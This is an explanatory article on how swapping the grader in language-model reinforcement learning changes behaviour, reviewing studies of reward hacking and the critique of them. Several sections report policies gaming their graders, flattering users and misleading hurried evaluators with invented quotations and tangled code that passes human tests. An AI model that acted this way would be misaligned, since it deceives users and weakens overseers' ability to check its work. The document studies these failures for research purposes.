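# Changing the Reward Source While Keeping the Training Prompts Fixed in Language Model Reinforcement Learning

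## What a grader is and how to test its effect

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models (LLMs) apply it after a model has learned to predict text and to follow instructions by imitating written examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model that imitates people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem. When an AI model supplies the preferences or the scores, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

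A grader is anything that turns a model's answer into a reward during training, whether a program, a model or a person. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes flatter their users, argue well for wrong answers, or sound more confident than their accuracy justifies. The cause may be the training prompts or the grader. In a grader swap, an experimenter trains the same starting model on the same prompts with a different grader, then compares the results to find out how much the grader matters.

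### The training loop

The training program draws a prompt from a fixed set, and the policy (the language model being trained) writes an answer. The grader returns a number, the reward, and an update rule adjusts the policy to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The loop then repeats with new prompts. Lambert notes that in the usual set-up, the reward applies to the whole answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The grader can therefore be swapped without changing the prompts. In a long conversation, the policy's replies would shape the user's next message, so changing the grader would soon change the prompts too.

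The two most common update rules are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, reinforces answers that score above the prediction, and limits the size of each update. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does not use a second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

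Neither rule uses any information about correctness other than the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

### Four kinds of grader

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. It ignores the reasoning, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning earns full reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined three widely used mathematics verifiers and found precision above 99%, meaning that nearly every answer they accepted was correct. Recall averaged only 86% because they rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". Tests for code err in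 the opposite direction. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%, so the original tests had accepted many wrong programs.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads an answer and scores it, with or without a reference answer. It can recognise the same quantity written in two forms, and it can score essays, which have no reference answer. It also tends to accept answers it should reject. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one LLM verifier in Gupta and Joshi's review accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based verifier accepted none. LLM judges can even accept responses that contain only a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B judged such responses correct 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so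 14.6% of the time.

A preference reward model starts from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to a prompt and pick one. The reward model then learns to give every answer a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice, usually by the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Correctness affects the score only to the extent that raters noticed it, alongside everything else they liked, because this procedure uses no answer key. According to Lambert, answers can score too well because they are wordy and sound confident, or because of accidents of training, such as a rare token that happens to raise the score when repeated. Raters also often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between raters of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF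 projects.

Many reward models are based on the judgments of people with limited time, who seldom score answers during training because that is too expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word pieces), and ten minutes to judge a program. In a pilot study, the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and did not try large or complicated inputs, so they would miss a fault that appears only on such inputs. The paper therefore distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is what untimed experts or a full test suite would give, the human reward is what a person with limited time gives, and the training reward, the only one that training optimises, is an automatic imitation of the human reward.

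### Three dispositions and how to measure them

Sycophancy is agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. Lambert cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. A common way to measure sycophancy is to ask the model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong suggestion from the user, and count how often the answer changes from right to wrong. The plain version is needed to tell sycophancy apart from not knowing the answer.

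Persuasive misleading means that wrong answers become more likely to pass as right, whether or not the model intends this. Measuring it requires a model, an evaluator and an answer key. Wen and colleagues record how often the model is correct, how often people approve its answers, how often people judge wrongly, and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Higher approval alone is weak evidence, since people also approve more answers when the model is correct more often. Stronger evidence is approval that rises more than correctness, together with a rising false positive rate. To keep the comparison fair, they compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and they find that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

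A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The confidence may be a percentage the model writes down, or a figure the experimenter calculates from the model's probabilities or from how often repeated samples agree. If a model gives 90% confidence for each answer in a batch and 70% of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Expected calibration error, a common summary, groups answers by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It counts underconfidence too, so the direction of the gap has to be reported separately.

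A grader that discourages one of these dispositions may not affect another. For example, a verifier that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't reward flattery itself, but it gives a confident wrong answer the same score as a hesitant one.

### What the reward does to the policy

Pure maximisation of reward has a degenerate solution. Korbak and colleagues point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on whichever answer scores best, and that this would happen even with a perfect grader. The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

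E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and E[R] is the average reward over the policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

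The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The term with Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at π = π*. The result holds whatever supplies R, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states it for RLHF and RLVR together.

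Suppose a starting model gives a plain, correct answer to some question 60% of the time and a confident, wrong answer the other 40%. Let β be 0.5. A verifier gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the wrong answer 0. A judge biased toward confident answers gives the correct answer 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.9.

| Answer | Starting share | Verifier pays | Share after verifier | Judge pays | Share after judge |
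|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 60% | 1 | 92% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Confident, wrong | 40% | 0 | 8% | 0.9 | 55% |

With the verifier, the correct answer has weight 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.43 and the other answer has weight 0.4 × e⁰ = 0.40, so the correct answer gets 4.43/4.83, or about 92%, of the total. With the judge, the weights are 0.6 × e^1.2 ≈ 1.99 and 0.4 × e^1.8 ≈ 2.42, so the correct answer gets about 45%. The prompt and the starting model are the same in both columns.

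Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every score would change nothing. The result also depends on how often the starting model gives each answer. If the starting model had given the confident wrong answer 5% of the time instead of 40%, the same judge would have raised that share only to about 9%. A grader's weakness therefore does the most damage when the starting model already produces the behaviour that the grader scores too highly, and comparisons of graders have to use the same starting model.

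Real runs only approximate this optimum, and some omit the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set β to zero because they saw no gain from the penalty. In that case, the formula indicates the direction in which the policy changes, but how far it changes depends on the length of the run.

### Telling the grader from the task

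In commercial training, the grader tends to change with the type of task. Lambert describes the final training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as using verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests. If a model trained this way turns out sycophantic, we can't tell from its training history whether the requests or the reward models caused the sycophancy.

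A two-by-two design can test a grader's effect. In this hypothetical example, four policies start from the same model and take the same sycophancy test after training. The invented figures below show the share of correct answers that each policy changes when a user suggests a wrong one.

| Training prompts | Rule-based verifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 10% | 20% |
| History questions | 16% | 46% |

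Across each row, switching from the verifier to the judge adds 10 points on arithmetic and 30 on history, which are the grader effects. Down each column, switching from arithmetic to history adds 6 points under the verifier and 26 under the judge, which are the task effects. The interaction is the difference between the two grader effects, 20 points. The judge does more harm on history, perhaps because false dates are harder for it to detect than false sums. If the bottom right cell had been 26%, the judge would have added 10 points on both tasks and the interaction would have been zero. Comparing only the verifier on arithmetic with the judge on history would give a difference of 36 points, without showing how much came from the grader, the task or their interaction.

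A grader swap fills in one row of this table, so it isolates the grader's effect only for the prompts in that row. The missing rows often can't be filled because no verifier exists for an essay or a piece of personal advice, so the cleanest swaps cluster on tasks with checkable answers. Each cell also needs several runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which ten runs on mathematics problems differed only in random seed, and five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

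### The proxy-and-gold design

The method goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments of a policy's answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained each policy with PPO against a single proxy and used the gold model only to score the results, not to supply the reward.

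The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This pattern, in which the policy exploits the proxy's errors, is known as reward hacking or over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). They could keep a the same for every size of proxy, but b was smaller for larger proxies, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

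Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to determine the role of data. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of running reinforcement learning. The attainable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever was smaller. A reward model trained on few comparisons therefore supports only a small change from the starting model, and two reward models trained on different amounts of data will not support the same amount of training.

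A gold model may share blind spots with its proxies, but an exact program avoids this problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter policy against a series of verifiers, each with one stage of the reward deliberately corrupted. An exact verifier also scores every answer, so the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward is visible at each training step.

### What else changes with the grader

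Changing the kind of grader often also changes the information it can use. A rule-based verifier has access to the reference answer. If a judge without that access replaces it, a further run using a judge with the reference answer is needed to tell which of the two changes mattered.

The effect of reward scale is less obvious. Doubling the judge's rewards in the example above, to 1.2 and 1.8, doesn't change its ranking of the answers, but it lowers the correct share from 45% to 31% because it has the same effect as halving β. Gao and colleagues shifted their reward models to a common zero and standardised the gold scores before comparing them. GRPO removes differences of scale during training by dividing by the standard deviation, but this also removes differences in how strongly graders favour one answer over another. In a group of ten answers, six right and four wrong, the verifier's rewards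 become +0.82 for each right answer and −1.22 for each wrong one. The judge's become −0.82 and +1.22, although the gap between its original rewards was less than a third as large as the verifier's.

Graders also differ in how often their rewards give the policy something to learn from. Under GRPO, a group of answers that all earn the same reward produces no update. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight answers will be entirely correct, and with a verifier none of those groups will produce an update. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that outcome-only rewards saturated within a few steps and left training with little signal afterwards. A judge's scores tie far less often, especially if they are fine-grained. Liu and colleagues had judges score answers from 0 to 9, then used as the reward the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability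 the judge gave to each. On a problem the policy has already mastered, such a judge still rewards small differences in style, which GRPO scales up to the same size as large ones.

Gupta and Joshi explain that if a grader's errors are random, they shrink the useful signal by the factor J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate), where a false negative is a right answer rejected. On MATH-500, the rule-based verifier had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so J is about 0.90. The LLM verifier had 33.6% and 16.2%, so J is about 0.50. If these values are used in the worked example as the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, the correct share settles near 90% and 80%, respectively. Random error alone would account for that difference, even if the grader had no bias toward confident wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion by a different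 analysis, in which a noisy run with a KL penalty settles between success and collapse, where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous, and in Gupta and Joshi's review they lead to plateaus or collapse. One way to separate the effects of random and exploitable errors is to add a run in which a verifier's rewards are flipped at random as often as the judge errs.

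Two policies trained for the same number of steps may also differ in how far they have moved from the starting model. In the example, the verifier's optimum has a KL divergence of 0.26 nats from the starting model, while the judge's has only 0.04 (nats are the units when KL divergence is computed with natural logarithms). Plotting behaviour against KL divergence instead of steps helps when comparing policies trained with the same method. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing different methods this way, because reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than picking the best of several samples. In their runs, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early, since the gold score depended on the KL divergence reached, whatever the size of the penalty.

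When the gold score rises and then falls during training, the choice of which checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) to test can reverse which grader looks better. Gupta and Joshi ask experimenters to report both the best and the final checkpoint. Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run in their main results table. In that table, a policy trained with a fine-tuned LLM verifier averages 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, slightly above the 55.0 of the policy trained with a rule-based verifier alone, even though the fine-tuned verifier's reward diverged from that of a GPT-4o oracle at around step 450.

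## Reading questions and programs judged by people with little time

Wen and colleagues trained language models with graders that imitate human judgment, then hired people to judge the results under a time limit. After training, people approved more of the answers, although the models were hardly more accurate. In an appendix, they replaced these graders with one that rewards only correctness, and the resulting models misled people far less. A later re-examination of the code found that in the reading experiments, neither the model nor the grader had enough of the text to tell right answers from wrong ones. That criticism applies much less to the programming experiments.

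### Tasks, rewards and training graders

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks whose answers could be checked for correctness. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Three to five readers with no time limit determined the correct choice. The researchers cut the four choices to two, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy picks one and writes an argument for it. APPS is a set of hard programming problems, which the policy solves by writing a Python program. Each problem has an average of 34 unit tests, which each run the program on one input and check the output.

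The oracle reward, one of the study's three rewards, is 1 if the policy picks the correct choice or writes a program that passes every test, and 0 otherwise. On QuALITY, it ignores the argument. The human reward is 1 if a person given three or ten minutes judges the output correct. These people evaluated finished policies and did not supply rewards during training.

The starting policy for the reading task was Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 531 existing answers with arguments. The starting policy for programming was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. PPO then trained the reading policy on 8,525 questions and the programming policy on 2,165 problems.

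The reading task used one of two reward models as its grader. The task-specific reward model learned from human verdicts on QuALITY answers, each with a supporting argument written by a person or GPT-4. These verdicts came from Khan and colleagues' earlier study of debate between AI models, in which judges had no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give two models the same prompt and pick the better reply.

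For programs, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the few simple tests people wrote in the pilot study. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. A test counted as easy if many of the starting model's programs passed it. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Correctness, as measured by the full test suite, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human verdicts.

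### What people accepted before and after training

Wen and colleagues recruited 35 readers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. They used a practice round to exclude careless evaluators and those who agreed blindly with the model. The readers could see the whole passage, but in three minutes they could read perhaps a fifth of it. The students could write and run their own tests.

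Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the starting policy or the trained one, and they never saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as rejection, which matters for the oracle results. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. On programs, the payments also discouraged answering "unsure", and the researchers warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

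| Training grader | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model (QuALITY) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena reward model (QuALITY) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests (APPS) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, readers misjudged its answers more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

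Wen and colleagues report that in the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4 and the evaluators' error rate by 7.4. These figures can be used to work out whether the extra approval went to right or wrong answers. Evaluators can err by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. The error rate is the sum of the two, and approval minus correctness is the first minus the second. If x and y are the changes in the two kinds of error, as shares of all answers, then x + y = 7.4 and x − y = 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2, so x = 9.3 and y = −1.9. Approved wrong answers therefore rose by 9.3 points and approved right answers by only 0.1, whereas general leniency would have raised approval of both.

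The researchers drew 200 questions on which the two policies were either both right or both wrong, in roughly equal numbers, so the false positive rates are based on about 100 questions for each grader. With one verdict per answer, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the Chatbot Arena model and 90% with the two easiest tests, so the effect probably did not come from a few gullible evaluators. Paired t-tests comparing each evaluator's error rate on the two policies gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The t-tests account for variation between people but not between training runs, and the paper describes only one trained policy for each grader.

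People did not try less hard on the trained policies' outputs either. Readers used the full three minutes for both policies. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained policy's programs and 540 on the starting policy's. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained policy's programs.

### How the wrong answers misled

On the reading task, both the starting and the trained policies invented evidence, but the starting policy's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. One trained policy supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations giving figures for the benefit to the British, American and Australian economies. The evaluator commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained policies also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong choice, which could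 mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

Training also made the arguments more consistent. The starting policy sometimes defended one choice at first and the other by the end, and evaluators noticed. After training, the argument usually supported the same choice throughout, and any faulty step was harder to find.

The trained policy's programs passed tests that people wrote during the evaluation and that were new to the policy. In one APPS problem, a bone lies under the first cup in a row, some positions have holes, and the program has to track the bone through a series of swaps. The starting policy's program could read past the end of a list, a common mistake that evaluators check for first. The trained policy's program avoided this mistake but looked for a hole only after each swap. It therefore fails when there is a hole under the first cup and the first swap moves the bone away,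 but it passed both tests that the evaluator wrote.

The trained policy's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more branching. For a problem about fitting points onto two parallel lines, the starting policy's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained policy's passed 32.6%. An evaluator spotted a missing condition in the starting policy's program by reading it. The trained policy's control flow was too tangled to check that way, so the evaluator ran three tests instead. The program passed all three, which made it more convincing than the starting policy's program even though it was less correct.

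Wen and colleagues also tried to recognise wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Other researchers had trained models called "sleeper agents" to write flawed code when a trigger appears. On those models, the original version of the method had separated flawed from sound programs with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. On the policy trained with the two easiest tests, even an improved version did little better than guessing. The policy may have learned which programs earn reward without representing the wrong ones as flawed, but one failed probe is weak evidence for this.

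### Rewarding correctness instead

The experiments so far compare a policy before and after training, so they can't separate the effect of the grader from that of further training on the same prompts. In Appendix B of their paper, Wen and colleagues swapped the grader by training again with the oracle reward, then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose on both tasks, which also confirmed that the training code could improve a policy. Human approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the imitation graders. The researchers concluded that flaws in those graders had led the policies to exploit human weaknesses.

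The reward swap is most controlled for programming, where both graders run unit tests and return 0 or 1, and differ only in how many tests a solution must pass. A program that fails on one input in ten would pass two randomly chosen tests 81% of the time but 34 tests only about 3% of the time. The two easiest tests would catch even fewer faulty programs than two random ones. With the full suite, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Besides making the reward more accurate, the full suite also means the policy receives it less often, because fewer programs pass all the tests.

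On QuALITY, the swap changed both the source of the reward and what it scored. The reward models scored the argument and the answer, but the oracle scored only the answer. Training with the oracle did not reward better arguments, so they stayed generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Because "unsure" counts as rejection, weak arguments keep the false positive rate low, but they also lead people to reject correct answers. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that the policy learned to explain itself honestly. Separating the two changes would require another grader that has the answer key and also scores the argument.

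### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to extend the study to AI feedback. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), later appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, which had published the original paper. When they reran the Chatbot Arena experiment with the original code, the reward again rose during training while accuracy slipped. Their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

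One possible explanation is in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the policy. Llama 2 can take 4,096 tokens, so the stories needed some cutting, but far less than this. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. To check GPT-4o as a judge, they had it answer the questions from the full stories, and it got 95% and 92% right.

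Both reward models that graded the answers had even less information. They received the question, the two choices and the policy's answer with its argument, but none of the story. The task-specific model's training examples also left out the story.

A grader in this position can only reward plausibility. If one story made choice A correct and another made choice B correct, it would give the same answer the same score in both cases. At best, the score can reflect the average correctness of answers that look like the one in front of it:

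E[oracle reward | question, choices, answer and argument]

Some visible features may correlate with correctness in the data the grader learned from, since someone defending a right answer has more genuine evidence to quote. Training a policy against the grader then breaks this correlation. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters approved 70% of arguments containing a specific quotation and 40% of those without one, and that a reward model learned to give rewards of 0.7 and 0.4. A policy that can't tell which choice is right can still put a quotation in every argument. If it starts with none, its average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while its accuracy stays at 50%. People who rate advice before they know how it turned out are in a similar position to the reward model.

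Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never disclosed these features. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also lists the policy's inputs without the story. Nothing in the table indicates that the code cut the stories, so few readers would have learned of the problem from it.

### Repairing the reading experiment

To test how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave the whole story to both the policy and the Chatbot Arena type of reward model. This required a longer context, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and asked the policy to reason before choosing, whereas the original had asked for the choice first.

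Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The policy also came to use both letters fairly evenly. A training curve in the appendix runs from 36% to 70%, with an early dip when many answers reached the length limit before stating a choice. A reward model based on general preferences pushed the policy towards accuracy when the policy could find the right answer and the grader could check it.

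Several things had changed at once, so they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and took them away from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. Yet reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return.

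This second result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the two faults were entirely responsible for the reward hacking. Both faults were present in the ablation but the hacking was absent, so the new model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it. Chandna and colleagues didn't separate the effects of those two changes. They argue that either explanation would show the original result to be fragile, which is fair. The new instructions are a plausible cause, because they have a checker label each quotation as verified or unverified and tell the reward model to distrust unverified ones. This reduces the reward for invented evidence even when the reward model can't see the story.

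Their definition of reward hacking is also a poor measure of whether a policy has learned to mislead people. A policy that starts at 49% on two-choice questions and can't tell which choice is right has almost no room to become less accurate. Its arguments could still become more convincing and raise its reward, but only people judging those arguments could detect this. The main evidence in the original study was also the jump in the false positive rate rather than the 1.8-point fall in accuracy.

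Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or repair the experiment with the task-specific reward model, although they expect it to have the same faults. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight A100 processors, and they could not afford more on an academic budget. It is therefore unknown whether the 28% of answers that the repaired policy still got wrong had become more convincing. If people accepted 70.2% of them, the rate after training in the original study, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions. With a policy that is 49% accurate and the original study's acceptance rate before training, 46.7%, they would do so on about 24%. People could therefore end up with slightly fewer false beliefs even if each error had become harder to catch.

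On programming, they inspected the set-up but did not rerun the training. The code cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, since longer programs would be cut short and score lower, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. If both graders were used with the same limits, as seems likely, the limits alone also can't explain the oracle comparison, in which people were misled much less after training with the full test suite.

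### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement in the critique's LessWrong version (2025). They describe the study as a model organism, a deliberately simplified case for studying a problem, and the flaws in the reward models as part of its design. They say they did not prompt or fine-tune the policies to deceive, and that no reward explicitly favoured deception. In their view, an exploitable grader does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, and the exploitation still had to carry over from an automatic grader to real people.

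They argue that the missing story simulates realistic supervision, because people with little time can't check a long article against every answer. They add that common training software truncates inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The first author had also told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in Khan and colleagues' debate study did not have the full story. The critics answer that those judges had other help, including debates between models and a tool that verified quotations.

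The reply is convincing on intent, because nothing in the set-up called for persuasion and graders with blind spots are common. It is less convincing on realism. The evaluators in the study had the passage and three minutes to search it, so they could look up a suspicious quotation. The reward models could not, which left them with less information than the hurried people they were meant to imitate. The original paper also presented its set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline, which is a stronger claim than calling it a model organism. The two sides still disagree, though Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead and consider the risk plausible for future models.

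### What the oracle comparison still isolates

The human measurements remain valid despite the faults in training. People read these outputs with the passage available and accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies. But the faults make it uncertain whether a preference reward model would have the same effect on a policy that could work out the answer.

Truncation weakens the oracle comparison less than it first appears to. Wen and colleagues describe no change to the prompts for this run. If the stories were cut in the same way, the policy lacked the same information with either grader, and the comparison still isolates the grader's effect on those prompts. The large rise in how often the policy misled evaluators required a grader that scored the arguments, and further training on truncated stories did not produce it by itself.

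Truncation limits how much the policy could learn from the oracle reward. If about 13% of questions are answerable and the policy guesses the rest, its accuracy can reach only about 13 + 87/2 = 56.5%, unless the wording of the choices hints at the answer. On most questions, then, the policy couldn't predict which answer would earn the reward, and the reward didn't favour any style of argument. The oracle result on QuALITY is best read as showing what happens without pressure to persuade, not as evidence that rewarding correctness makes arguments honest.

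The reading experiments fit into a table according to who had the information:

| | Grader without the story or answer key | Grader with the story or answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sees a fragment | Wen and colleagues, main runs: accuracy flat, false positives up sharply | Wen and colleagues, oracle run: accuracy up, false positives up much less |
| Policy sees the whole story | No experiment | Chandna and colleagues: accuracy from 49% to 72%, false positives not measured |

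The right-hand column mixes an answer key with a reward model that reads the story, and the bottom row uses a newer model, so the cells are not strictly comparable. The empty cell is the case where a policy can find the right answer but its grader can't check it. Neither study tested this case on the reading task, though it is the one that most concerns people who worry about supervising highly capable models.

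The programming experiments come closer to changing the reward source while keeping the prompts fixed. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions reached the policy intact, and the grader could run the code but tested too little of it. Replacing two easy tests with the full suite raised correctness and largely kept the policy from becoming more misleading. This is the study's strongest evidence that the grader was responsible, although it comes from ten evaluators and no one has repeated it.

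## Mathematics problems scored by an answer checker, a weaker judge or a judge with a critic

The reading experiments did not test the case where the policy can find the right answer but its grader often can't check it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this case with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained the same starting model on the same problems with three graders: a program that has the answer, a weaker language model that doesn't, and the same weaker model after a critic has argued against the solution. Accuracy rose most with the program. With the weaker model alone, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

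### Three graders for one set of problems

The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The researchers used half for training and half for validation. The policy is a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had already learned from written examples. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen during training. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy starts slightly below that level and soon surpasses it.

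For each problem, the policy reasons in private and then writes a visible solution with a final answer. Its prompt mentions a judge, who may be less capable than the policy, and an opponent named Bob, who will look for errors.

The answer checker gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The judge reads the problem and the visible solution, without the reference answer, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward r is the share of favourable votes. In the third set-up, called debate, the judge also reads a critique before voting. The solver receives r and the critic receives 1 − r. In every set-up, a badly formatted response earns a negative reward. Critiques have a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and longer ones lose reward in proportion to the excess.

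One model learns to be both the solver and the critic. For each problem, the training program picks a role at random, samples several responses in that role, and updates the model on those responses only. About half of each batch therefore trains the solver and half the critic. The critic and the judge together grade the solver, so the solver's grader changes during training as the critic changes.

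Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that only the solver's first response matters after training. They therefore accept a critic that attacks every solution as hard as it can, even with false objections, as long as the solutions improve.

The judge lacks the reference answer, so replacing the checker with the judge changes both the grader and the information available to it. The judge still lacks the reference answer when the critic is added, so the two judge-based graders differ only in the critique and the training that goes with it.

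### Tracking the judge's errors

Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers to check the judge's verdicts, but only the answer-checker run used them for reward. They summarised the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP counts the right answers the judge accepts, and TN counts the wrong answers it rejects. FP counts the wrong answers it accepts, and FN counts the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0.

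When most answers are right, a judge's accuracy can stay high even if it accepts most of the wrong ones. Suppose that 75 of 100 hypothetical answers are right, and that a judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.40. If it later accepts 74 of the right ones and 22 of the wrong ones, its accuracy drops only to 77%, but its MCC drops to 0.24. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, so it can be used to detect exploitation by either side.

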